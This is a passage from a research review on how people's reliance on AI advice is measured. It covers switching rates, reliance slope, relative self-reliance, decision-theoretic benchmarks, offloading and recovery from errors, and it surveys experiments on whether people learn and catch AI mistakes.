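The switching rate leaves out that overlap by measuring how often a person who disagrees with the AI changes their answer after seeing the AI's. The clerk switches in 57 of 80 disagreements, or 71%. Some researchers divide by all decisions instead, which would give 28.5% for the same behaviour, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

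Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If the clerk thinks a trip should cost £400, the AI says £600, and he settles on £550, he has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The weight is the same whether the right figure is £580, in which case the move was sensible, or £420, in which case he has gone from £20 out to £130 out. Groups that behave very differently can also have the same average weight. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway to the AI's figure, and also if half the group ignore the AI and half copy it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

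None of these figures depends on whether the advice was right, so researchers usually separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The over-reliance rate, which 13 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies report, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. The clerk ends up with the AI's answer in 32 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, so his over-reliance rate is 80%. His under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that he rejects, which is 15 of 160, or 9%.

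Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones gives what Lee calls the reliance slope:

reliance slope = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong).

For the clerk, this is 91% minus 80%, or about 11 points. He accepts nearly everything, and he is only slightly less likely to accept when the AI is wrong.

The slope is useful because a user's trust and acceptance rate can both match an AI system's accuracy even when she doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a user expects that accuracy and accepts 90% of the outputs, but picks them at random. Out of 1,000 outputs, she accepts 810 right ones and 90 wrong ones, and rejects 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Her slope is zero because she accepts 90% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. If she accepted everything, she would let through 10 more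 wrong outputs but keep 90 more right ones.

The slope measures resolution, although Lee treats a steep one as a sign of good calibration. A user who accepts 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones has a slope of 50 points. A user who accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same slope, but rejects far more right answers and accepts far fewer wrong ones.

Adding the two kinds of success together, instead of subtracting, can also mislead, because when most advice is right, the combined score goes up if people just follow more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This doesn't show that the explanations helped people spot bad advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with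 them, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Of the 32 wrong AI answers the clerk accepted, 20 matched the answer he had already given. It seems unfair to count those as over-reliance, since he would have got them wrong without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case where the person's first answer matches the AI's. They argue that when the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on himself.

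They calculate two ratios from the disagreements:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by taking the AI's right answer / all cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer / all cases where only the person was right

The clerk's relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 0.75, and his relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. He usually accepts good advice, but he also accepts most of the bad advice. By this count his over-reliance is 60% (12 of 20) rather than 80%.

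In the hotel review experiment, explanations raised average relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, which could be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. That is reasonable, but 16 reviews are few for these ratios. A participant who was initially right about half the time would have had only about four cases for each ratio, so one decision could move a score by 25 percentage points.

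The two ratios also do not show whether someone relies on an AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues would call a person's reliance appropriate if the final accuracy is higher than either the person's or the AI's accuracy alone. The clerk fails this test at 76.5% because the AI alone scores 80%. If he had followed the AI every time, his accuracy would have risen to 80%, but his relative self-reliance would have dropped to zero, the worst possible score. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues for similar reasons that researchers should distinguish reliance from decision quality.

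Calculating either ratio requires a first answer from the person. Experimenters can require one, but outside the laboratory people turn to AI largely to avoid doing the work themselves. The office worker would have to tighten her whole report herself before anyone could calculate her relative self-reliance.

### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

The clerk seems to over-rely on the AI because he accepts most of its wrong answers, but he also does worse than the AI alone, which suggests he should have followed it more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction is common in published experiments. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

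They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The clerk's is 57/80, or 71%. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who faces the same choices and has the same information. The comparison uses four quantities, all measured in the payoff of the task, which here is simply accuracy:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. For the clerk's claims it is 80%.
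- The rational benchmark, R, is the best anyone could do by choosing case by case. If the information in each claim were enough to tell who was right, this would be 90%, because in 20 claims both answers are wrong.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rm, is the best anyone could do while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. With 57 switches, all of them in cases where the AI is right, accuracy would be 88.5%.
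- The behavioural performance, B, is what the person achieved, which is 76.5%.

The value of combining person and AI is Δ = R − R₀, or 10 points. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B)/Δ

The clerk's reliance loss is 1.5/10, or 0.15, and his discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because he ended up below the baseline. The rational decision-maker would have followed the AI in 75% of disagreements. The clerk followed it in 71%, so he relied on it slightly too little. Almost 90% of his loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. He still chose better than chance, because switching at random the same number of times would have made him right only about 74% of the time.

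In this report's terms, reliance loss is close to the loss from poor calibration, and discrimination loss is close to the loss from poor resolution. Telling the clerk to trust the AI a bit more would recover little of what he loses. He needs to know which claims it gets wrong, or have a way to catch the errors later.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when to accept the advice, rather than try to adjust their overall trust.

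Two other reanalyses show how the benchmarks are useful. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from adding human judgement. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to show people and AI doing better together than the AI alone, whatever the interface. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who saw the AI's prediction at once and people who first made their own, but Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount.

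The clerk's 90% benchmark is generous because it assumes that the claims contain enough information to tell every case apart. Guo and colleagues face the same problem because each hotel review is unique, so the data cannot show how often the AI would be right on others exactly like it. Their main analysis treats the data as the true distribution, which in effect gives the rational decision-maker hindsight and makes people's discrimination loss look larger. As a check, they grouped similar cases and let the decision-maker learn only from the groups, and their conclusions held. At the other extreme, if nothing about a claim showed whether the clerk or the AI was right, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and the clerk would be relying on it far too little.

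### Longer work with language models

The usual measures require a clear decision, like the one the clerk makes on each claim. Ibrahim and colleagues argue in the current version of their review that these measures fail when people work with language models, partly because there is often no such decision. A writer may go back and forth with a chatbot for an hour, keep its outline, discard its figures and adopt its phrasing without noticing. It is hard to say when she relied on it, or for what.

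Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance at several levels. Researchers could count the edits between the user's draft and the final text, compare the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, and track how much users adopt from one turn of a conversation to the next. These measures show how much of the AI's work users keep, but not whether what they keep is wrong. To address this, they suggest running controlled studies with planted errors and recording whether people check the AI's work, for example by opening the sources a chatbot cites.

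They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if she relies on the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted. This suits recoverable errors better than a score that ignores what happens after she accepts the model's answer, because a mistake she fixes in time may not affect the outcome. But people can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI or succeed by luck. For advice about a career or a relationship, researchers might have to wait weeks to learn the outcome, and even then there may be no agreed standard of success.

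Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much work a person hands over. Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and divides the session into n steps. A language model then estimates how an average person would have done the AI-assisted steps by hand, which gives a longer sequence of m steps. The score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (m − n)/m.

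A programmer who finishes a task in 6 steps that would otherwise take 10 has a score of 0.4. The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, half of whom had one hour for a programming task and half of whom had four. Earlier research suggests people rely on tools more when they are short of time. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour sessions and 0.31 in the four-hour sessions, a statistically significant difference.

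Developers in the two groups reported almost identical mental effort. The share of AI-written code in the finished program did not differ significantly either, but it was about three times as high in the short sessions (15% against 5%), so with more than 40 people this difference might well have been significant too.

People can hand a lot of work to an AI without over-relying on it. To tell the two apart, Padmakumar and colleagues also asked developers ten questions about how their own program worked. Those who had offloaded more generally understood less, but some had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn. The score also depends on a guess about what people would have done without the AI. Human raters found over 85% of the sampled guesses at least plausible.

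### What happens after acceptance

Suppose the clerk goes through his claims again at the end of the month and reverses 9 of the 12 decisions in which he had replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. He is now right on 162 claims, or 81%, more than the AI alone. By Schemmer and colleagues' accuracy test, his reliance has gone from inappropriate to appropriate. But his relative self-reliance is still 0.40 and his over-reliance rate is still 80%, because both depend only on what he accepted at the time.

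A second clerk accepts every answer the AI gives and spends the time he saves on rechecking. If he finds and corrects 15 of the AI's 40 errors, he is right 87.5% of the time, but his relative self-reliance and reliance slope are both zero. An interface with easy undo encourages people to work this way, and by the standard measures, working this way would count as the worst possible over-reliance.

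Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI agree, so they also miss shared errors. The first clerk still has 38 wrong decisions after his review, and 20 of them are claims that he and the AI both got wrong. These errors are probably the hardest to notice, because the AI confirmed what he already thought.

Lee recommends that organisations use their records to measure recovery. One measure is the rollback rate, the share of decisions that people reverse after review, which is 4.5% for the clerk (9 of 200). Lee also proposes recording how long people take to accept or override advice, how often they refer a case to someone else, and how often they avoid a wrong recommendation in a high-risk case. These measures are practical because many systems already log such events. But a low rollback rate is ambiguous, because the log looks the same whether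 the AI makes few mistakes or people miss them.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, takes a different approach and measures how well people's performance holds up when an AI gets worse. The framework divides performance at each point after the change by performance before it. The average shortfall is the functional loss, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score for how much of the person's performance survives:

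score = 1 − average of max(0, 1 − performance now / performance before).

Liu applied this to an earlier chess experiment in which the AI's advice went from 80% right to 20% right after the twentieth move. Players made good final choices 70% of the time before the change, 21% in the next five trials and 33% in the five after that, for a score of 0.385. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, hardly changed in quality, so the decline came from the advice. Of the 48 players whose starting record was good enough to analyse individually, about 8% got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

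For experiments with only occasional wrong advice, Liu compares people's accuracy before and after they see the AI's advice, using only the cases where the AI is wrong. In an art task with 244 people, accuracy on these cases fell from 51% to 34%. In a skin diagnosis task with 223 people, who averaged 15.5 years of experience in dermatology, it fell from 51% to 44%. In the art task, people who were better at resisting bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good, so Liu wants researchers to report results for both kinds of advice.

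Another of Liu's reanalyses suggests that better calibration does not always protect people from an AI's mistakes. In a logic experiment, a tutorial made participants better at judging their own performance. Among those who started out miscalibrated, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but their accuracy when the AI was wrong did not noticeably improve. Because this is calibration of self-assessment rather than of trust in the AI, it is only indirect evidence about trust.

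Liu's recovery also differs somewhat from the kind that matters for recoverable errors. The chess players chose better on later trials but could not change the bad choices they had already made. A researcher could adapt the framework by measuring accuracy a third time, after people have had a chance to review their work. In the 40 claims where the AI was wrong, the first clerk's accuracy was 50% before advice, 20% after it, and 42.5% after his review.

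### Measuring recoverable errors

A fuller measure would include the three quantities that determine the effective cost of an error: the share of errors caught (q), the cost of reversing a caught error (r) and the harm from an uncaught one (β). Suppose r is 0.2 and β is 9. For the clerk who catches 9 of his 12 wrongly accepted answers, the effective cost is 2.4 per error. For a colleague with identical reliance scores who catches only 3 of 12, it is 6.8, nearly three times as much.

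To estimate q, researchers need to know about the errors people missed, which activity logs don't record. They can plant known errors in the AI's output or have experts check a random sample of finished work. Planted errors are easier to count but may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own. Researchers should also count how often people reverse correct output, since someone who reversed everything would catch every error.

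Studies should record when each error occurred and when the person noticed it, because delay can make an error harder to reverse. If a company pays an employee's false claim before a clerk reviews it, correcting the error means asking the employee for the money back. The length of the study also affects the results, because an error that someone would have found the next morning counts as missed if the experiment ends after an hour.

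Measures of repair effort should include the time people spend searching for errors as well as fixing them. Otherwise a clerk who rechecks 200 claims to find 9 mistakes would look as efficient as one whose software marks the doubtful claims. Researchers should also count the errors left at the end and weight them by harm, because one false claim for £5,000 may matter more than twenty for £10 each.

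With such a record, researchers could test Glassman and colleagues' claim. They could tell some participants how reliable the AI is on each kind of task and others only its average reliability, then let half of each group undo decisions to accept its output. If the claim is right, the detailed information should help people who can undo mistakes less than it helps people who can't.

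## Experiments on whether people learn when an AI errs

A person who cannot take back a decision has to know beforehand which of an AI system's outputs to accept. Since 2019, researchers have tested how well people learn this. People do fairly well if the AI's errors follow a simple, fixed rule and if they find out at once whether each answer was right. Otherwise, they tend to form little more than an overall impression of how reliable the AI is.

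### Learning a simple rule

Bansal and colleagues studied whether people learn when an AI errs, using a game set on an assembly line. Objects such as a small blue square went past, and an AI called Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. The player either accepted the label or pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The game then showed the result. Because the true labels were random, players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only to recognize the ones Marvin got wrong, for instance every small circle.

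With these payments, accepting a label is worthwhile if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on that sort of object. In a companion experiment with the same payments, Marvin started out right exactly 80% of the time. A player who always accepted the label, or always computed it, would earn nothing on average, while a player who knew the rule behind Marvin's errors would earn 3.2 cents a round. Because coarse trust earns nothing in this game, a player's score measures how much precise trust they have acquired.

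Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On average, players got closer to the best possible play as the game went on, but learning could be slow. One player, who could see three features of each object, took about 45 rounds to learn the very simple rule that Marvin was wrong about small circles, even with instant feedback on every round. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to reject those but kept accepting small blue ones. She then learned to reject the blue ones, accepted a red one again by mistake, and only then worked out that colour did not matter.

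Scores were lower when Marvin was wrong about two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. They also generally fell as players saw more features of each object, which gave them more possible rules to consider. But when Marvin was wrong about only one kind of object, scores rose as the rule named more features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. They report in the companion paper, however, that rules with fewer features are easier to learn, so a higher score does not always mean that players understood the rule better.

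Randomness made learning much harder. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never about others, the share of players choosing the best action still rose towards 100%. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share stayed near 50%. The payments may explain part of this failure. Accepting Marvin's label for an object that didn't fit the rule earned 4 cents if Marvin was always right about such objects, but only 1 cent on average if it was right 85% of the time, so players had much less to gain from learning the rule.

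Real AI systems seldom fail only where a simple rule predicts, so the version players could not learn is probably the most realistic. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, making learning look easier than it was.

### When an update moves the error boundary

In the companion experiment, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin halfway through a 150-round game, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Players did better after an update that only removed errors, but those who faced new kinds of error scored lower than players whose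 Marvin was never updated.

A worked example shows how an update that makes Marvin more accurate can reduce a player's earnings so much. Suppose a player has learned the old rule perfectly, and the new errors all fall on objects that she has learned to accept. Out of 100 objects, she still rejects 20 that Marvin now gets right. She accepts the other 80, but Marvin now gets 15 of them wrong. She earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16, or 20 cents, compared with 320 cents before the update. A player who accepted everything would now earn 100 cents, so precise trust that is out of date can be worse than coarse trust.

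Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary machine learning produces updates like this. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The later models performed better overall, but they were wrong on 24% to 60% of the cases that the earlier ones had got right. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so these figures are probably higher than is typical. Penalising new errors during training reduced them, at first with little loss of accuracy.

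### Separate strengths and types of error

Real AI systems are often more accurate on some subjects than others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice this. In the study, 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. Workers could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurately estimating the other player's score.

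The researchers picked AI systems that scored about the same as the human players on each subject. Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, but another person by only 0.8. With feedback, estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. Even after 16 sets, workers rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

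A statistical model with four abilities predicted the workers' estimates better than a model with one, which shows that they formed a separate expectation for each subject. But their estimates stayed too close to the AI's average, so they underrated the AI in its best subjects and overrated it in its worst. They also assumed, more than they did with people, that an AI good at one subject would be good at the others.

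This is close to coarse trust, though the workers saw the AI's results on only 48 questions per subject. At best, they could have estimated its accuracy on a subject to within about 14 percentage points. They also never had to act on their estimates, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 58 people who already played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each participant judged 60 videos alone and then 80 with advice from a simulated AI, and was given the right answer for the first 40 of those 80.

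The AI was right 75% of the time for everyone, but its mix of errors differed between groups. For one group, it missed stalls as often as it raised false alarms. For another, nine out of ten errors were missed stalls, and for the rest, nine out of ten were false alarms. At the end, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI made, and 62% thought it made both types equally often. Of the 33 players who answered this question after working with an AI that made mostly one type of error, only 9 named the right type.

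Players had seen only ten of the AI's errors with feedback. But if both types were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time, so someone who kept a tally would probably have noticed the pattern.

Even so, the AI's advice raised average accuracy from 66% to 73%. The effect depended on how good players were without it.

| Players, by accuracy without AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
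|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 players) | 51% | 67% | 23% | 64% |
| Middle (33 players) | 68% | 74% | 23% | 40% |
| High (9 players) | 88% | 88% | 9% | 20% |

The best players rejected most of the wrong advice, probably because they could see for themselves that it was wrong. The type of error mattered for the same reason. Working alone, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so they could more easily spot a false alarm than a missed stall. They rejected 68% of wrong advice from the AI that mostly raised false alarms and 48% from the one that mostly missed stalls. This partly supports Glassman and colleagues, because people who could judge the case themselves did not need to know where the AI fails. But the nine players who were best at catching the AI's errors gained nothing from its help.

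Both experiments predate today's language models. Results from experts working with newer systems look much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 expert quiz players worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches and decided 1,440 times whether to adopt the AI's answers. They missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them 1.5% of the time. The teams did better than either the people or the AI agents alone. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to who was right, so the players probably relied on their own knowledge.

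### How a language model words its answers

Chatbot users seldom learn whether answers were right, so they often have to judge them by how they read. In one experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. For GPT-3.5, one of the three models they used, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

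People's confidence in an answer depended strongly on these opening words. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers had given each question every style of answer about equally often, so "I am sure" was no more likely to introduce a right answer than "I am not sure". Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn this.

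Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these cases, people's expectations were better calibrated and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people who had no better answer of their own.

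The models are now old (the others were PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Newer ones make fewer errors, but that doesn't mean people find the remaining errors easier to spot.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI systems often fail at something simple after succeeding at something difficult, when a user might reasonably expect the opposite. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research study of how people respond to such failures.

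Researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would win them 50 cents. They could lose money by bidding more than they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If people had multiplied the prize by the success rate they had seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents rather than 6. People may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt, but neither reason would easily explain why bids differed so little between groups.

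Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more. In a survey, people's expectations of AI's usefulness did fall slightly more after such errors.

People may have learned which diagrams the tool fails on even though their bids were similar. Someone who saw it fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less on simple ones and more on complex ones, leaving her average unchanged. Testing whether people learned this pattern would require comparing their bids separately for simple and complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest a further experiment that varies how easy the pattern of errors is to learn.

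### Accepting answers that are wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check an AI's answer when they could work out the right one themselves. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

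In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a reliance slope of only 13 points.

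The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because people chose when to consult it and many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who could use it were right 31.5% of the time on questions where it was set to be wrong, and 71.0% of the time where it was set to be right.

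Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

The chatbot's errors in this experiment were random, so nobody could have learned an error boundary. People could protect themselves only by checking each answer, and most who consulted the chatbot either did not check or checked badly. Haste does not seem to be the main reason, because in a second experiment with 485 people, those with 30 seconds per question followed 72% of the wrong answers and those with unlimited time followed 75%.

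A third experiment offered half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and gave them immediate feedback on each answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the result does not show which of them helped.

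### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer and has no better one can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say they did not know.

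The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. They did this because if the AI were usually right, following it instead of saying "I don't know" would be sensible, and nobody could tell whether people had stopped thinking about what they knew. The experiments therefore do not measure how much harm AI advice does in everyday use, where it is right far more often.

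In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved responses. This time, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The fourth experiment, which had 843 participants, reminded them of these payments before every question.

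| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With AI, the share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%, so the AI must have led some people to give up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. People were also more confident with AI. In an earlier experiment, people without AI or payments rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 76.

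Payments made people more careful. In the experiment with reminders, people offered payments asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined to answer somewhat more often. But they still did badly enough that, on these figures, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments with payments.

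The pattern was similar in an experiment where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, much like an AI-written summary above search results. When no money was at stake, 35% of answers were "I don't know" without AI, compared with 1% with it.

Larger payments might have worked better. However, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) found in *When Thinking Pays Off* that although well-designed incentives improved decisions made with AI, badly designed ones could make them worse.

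Participants got no warning that the AI was weak on such questions. Most had probably found AI useful for other factual questions, and they seem to have extended their trust to details that few people write about. A user with finer-grained trust would have known to doubt these answers, but that knowledge can go out of date quickly. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the hardest one but often got the others right.

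### What a chance to undo would change

These experiments show that fine-grained trust is hard to acquire even under favourable conditions. Marvin's errors followed a fixed rule, and players saw each one immediately. A chatbot user faces thousands of kinds of question, errors that follow no obvious rule, and updates that can move the error boundary, so expecting most users to learn that boundary in detail would be unrealistic.

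These experiments don't settle whether people need to learn when an AI errs, because the participant's decision was always final, so an accepted error did its full harm. Suppose a player in Marvin's game later notices a share q of the wrong labels she has accepted, and can cancel them for free. If Marvin is right 80% of the time and she accepts everything, she earns 3.2q cents a round on average, compared with 3.2 cents for a player who knows exactly when Marvin errs. Someone who catches 90% of Marvin's errors afterward would therefore earn 90% as much as that expert, without knowing anything about where Marvin goes wrong.

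We can't estimate q from these experiments, because the feedback was unlike what people get in ordinary work. Bansal and colleagues told players about every error immediately. With an undo button, those players could have caught all of Marvin's errors, and coarse trust would have been as good as precise trust. Steyvers and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, and neither did Marcoccia and colleagues, so an undo button would have been almost useless to either group.

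People at work are usually somewhere in between, because they discover some mistakes and never learn of others. A program might crash or a customer complain, and someone discovers a mistake they had accepted days earlier. Marcoccia and colleagues found high confidence in wrong answers, which would presumably make people less likely to go back and look for mistakes.

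## Experiments on whether people notice and correct AI errors

People who can catch an AI system's mistakes by checking its work don't need to know as much beforehand about where it fails. Researchers have tested how well people catch these mistakes when they read with AI help, solve puzzles, rate teaching videos and supervise agents. People catch nearly all mistakes that are obvious at a glance, but they usually miss at least half when checking takes effort.

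### A reading tool that hides nothing

Glassman and colleagues believe that one interface fully meets their specification, so its user study is the closest thing to a test of their claim. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which shows the original text but prints the less important words in lighter grey. It uses GPT-4 to shorten a paragraph repeatedly by deleting words, until the model makes no more cuts. Words deleted in the first round are the lightest grey, and words that are never deleted stay black. The black words still form grammatical sentences, so a reader can skim them alone. If the AI greys out something the reader needs, the reader can still see it.

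In the main experiment, 18 people each read three passages from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and answered four questions about each. One passage had the AI's shading, one was plain text, and one was shaded by word frequency, with common words in lighter grey. People took 8 minutes 7 seconds on average with the AI's shading, about a minute longer with plain text, and 9.5 minutes with frequency shading. They scored significantly higher with the AI's shading than with plain text.

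So the tool helped people read, but the experiment did not test whether they caught its mistakes. Gu and colleagues planted no errors, did not compare the tool with an AI-written summary, and reported no survey ratings of trust. Glassman and colleagues say these readers could recognise and recover from any AI choices that harmed them, but they infer this from the tool's design, which hides nothing. The closest direct evidence is one reader's complaint that the tool had greyed out transition words. Most participants liked being able to skip the grey words, but readers who skip a word cannot notice that the tool was wrong to grey it out.

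The results for frequency shading are less encouraging for the claim. Readers could tell that this shading was poor, rating how much sense its choice of grey words made at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.9 for the AI's shading. Every word was legible and they were free to ignore the shading, yet they scored significantly lower than with plain text. Bad shading may distract readers even when they know it is bad. Even so, the result suggests that people can recognise a system's choices as bad, have an easy way around them, and still do worse than without the system.

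In an earlier experiment with 18 other people, one version had a slider that let readers hide the paler words. Gu and colleagues later dropped the slider, partly because readers can't notice a mistake in text they can't see. But compared with people who had plain text, those with the slider answered about three-quarters of a question more on average, and those with the ordinary shading about half a question more. The study was small and the difference between the slider and the shading could be chance, but keeping every word visible had no measurable advantage.

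### The cost of checking

People often accept wrong answers because checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

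Vasconcelos and colleagues did not set out to test the claim about recoverable errors, but their maze experiments suit it well. They spread the AI's errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. They also gave participants no accuracy figure, and no feedback after the training rounds. Participants could form only a rough overall impression of the AI, so they had to check its answers to avoid its errors.

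Seeing the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze that large. When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line, people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as when they saw no path.

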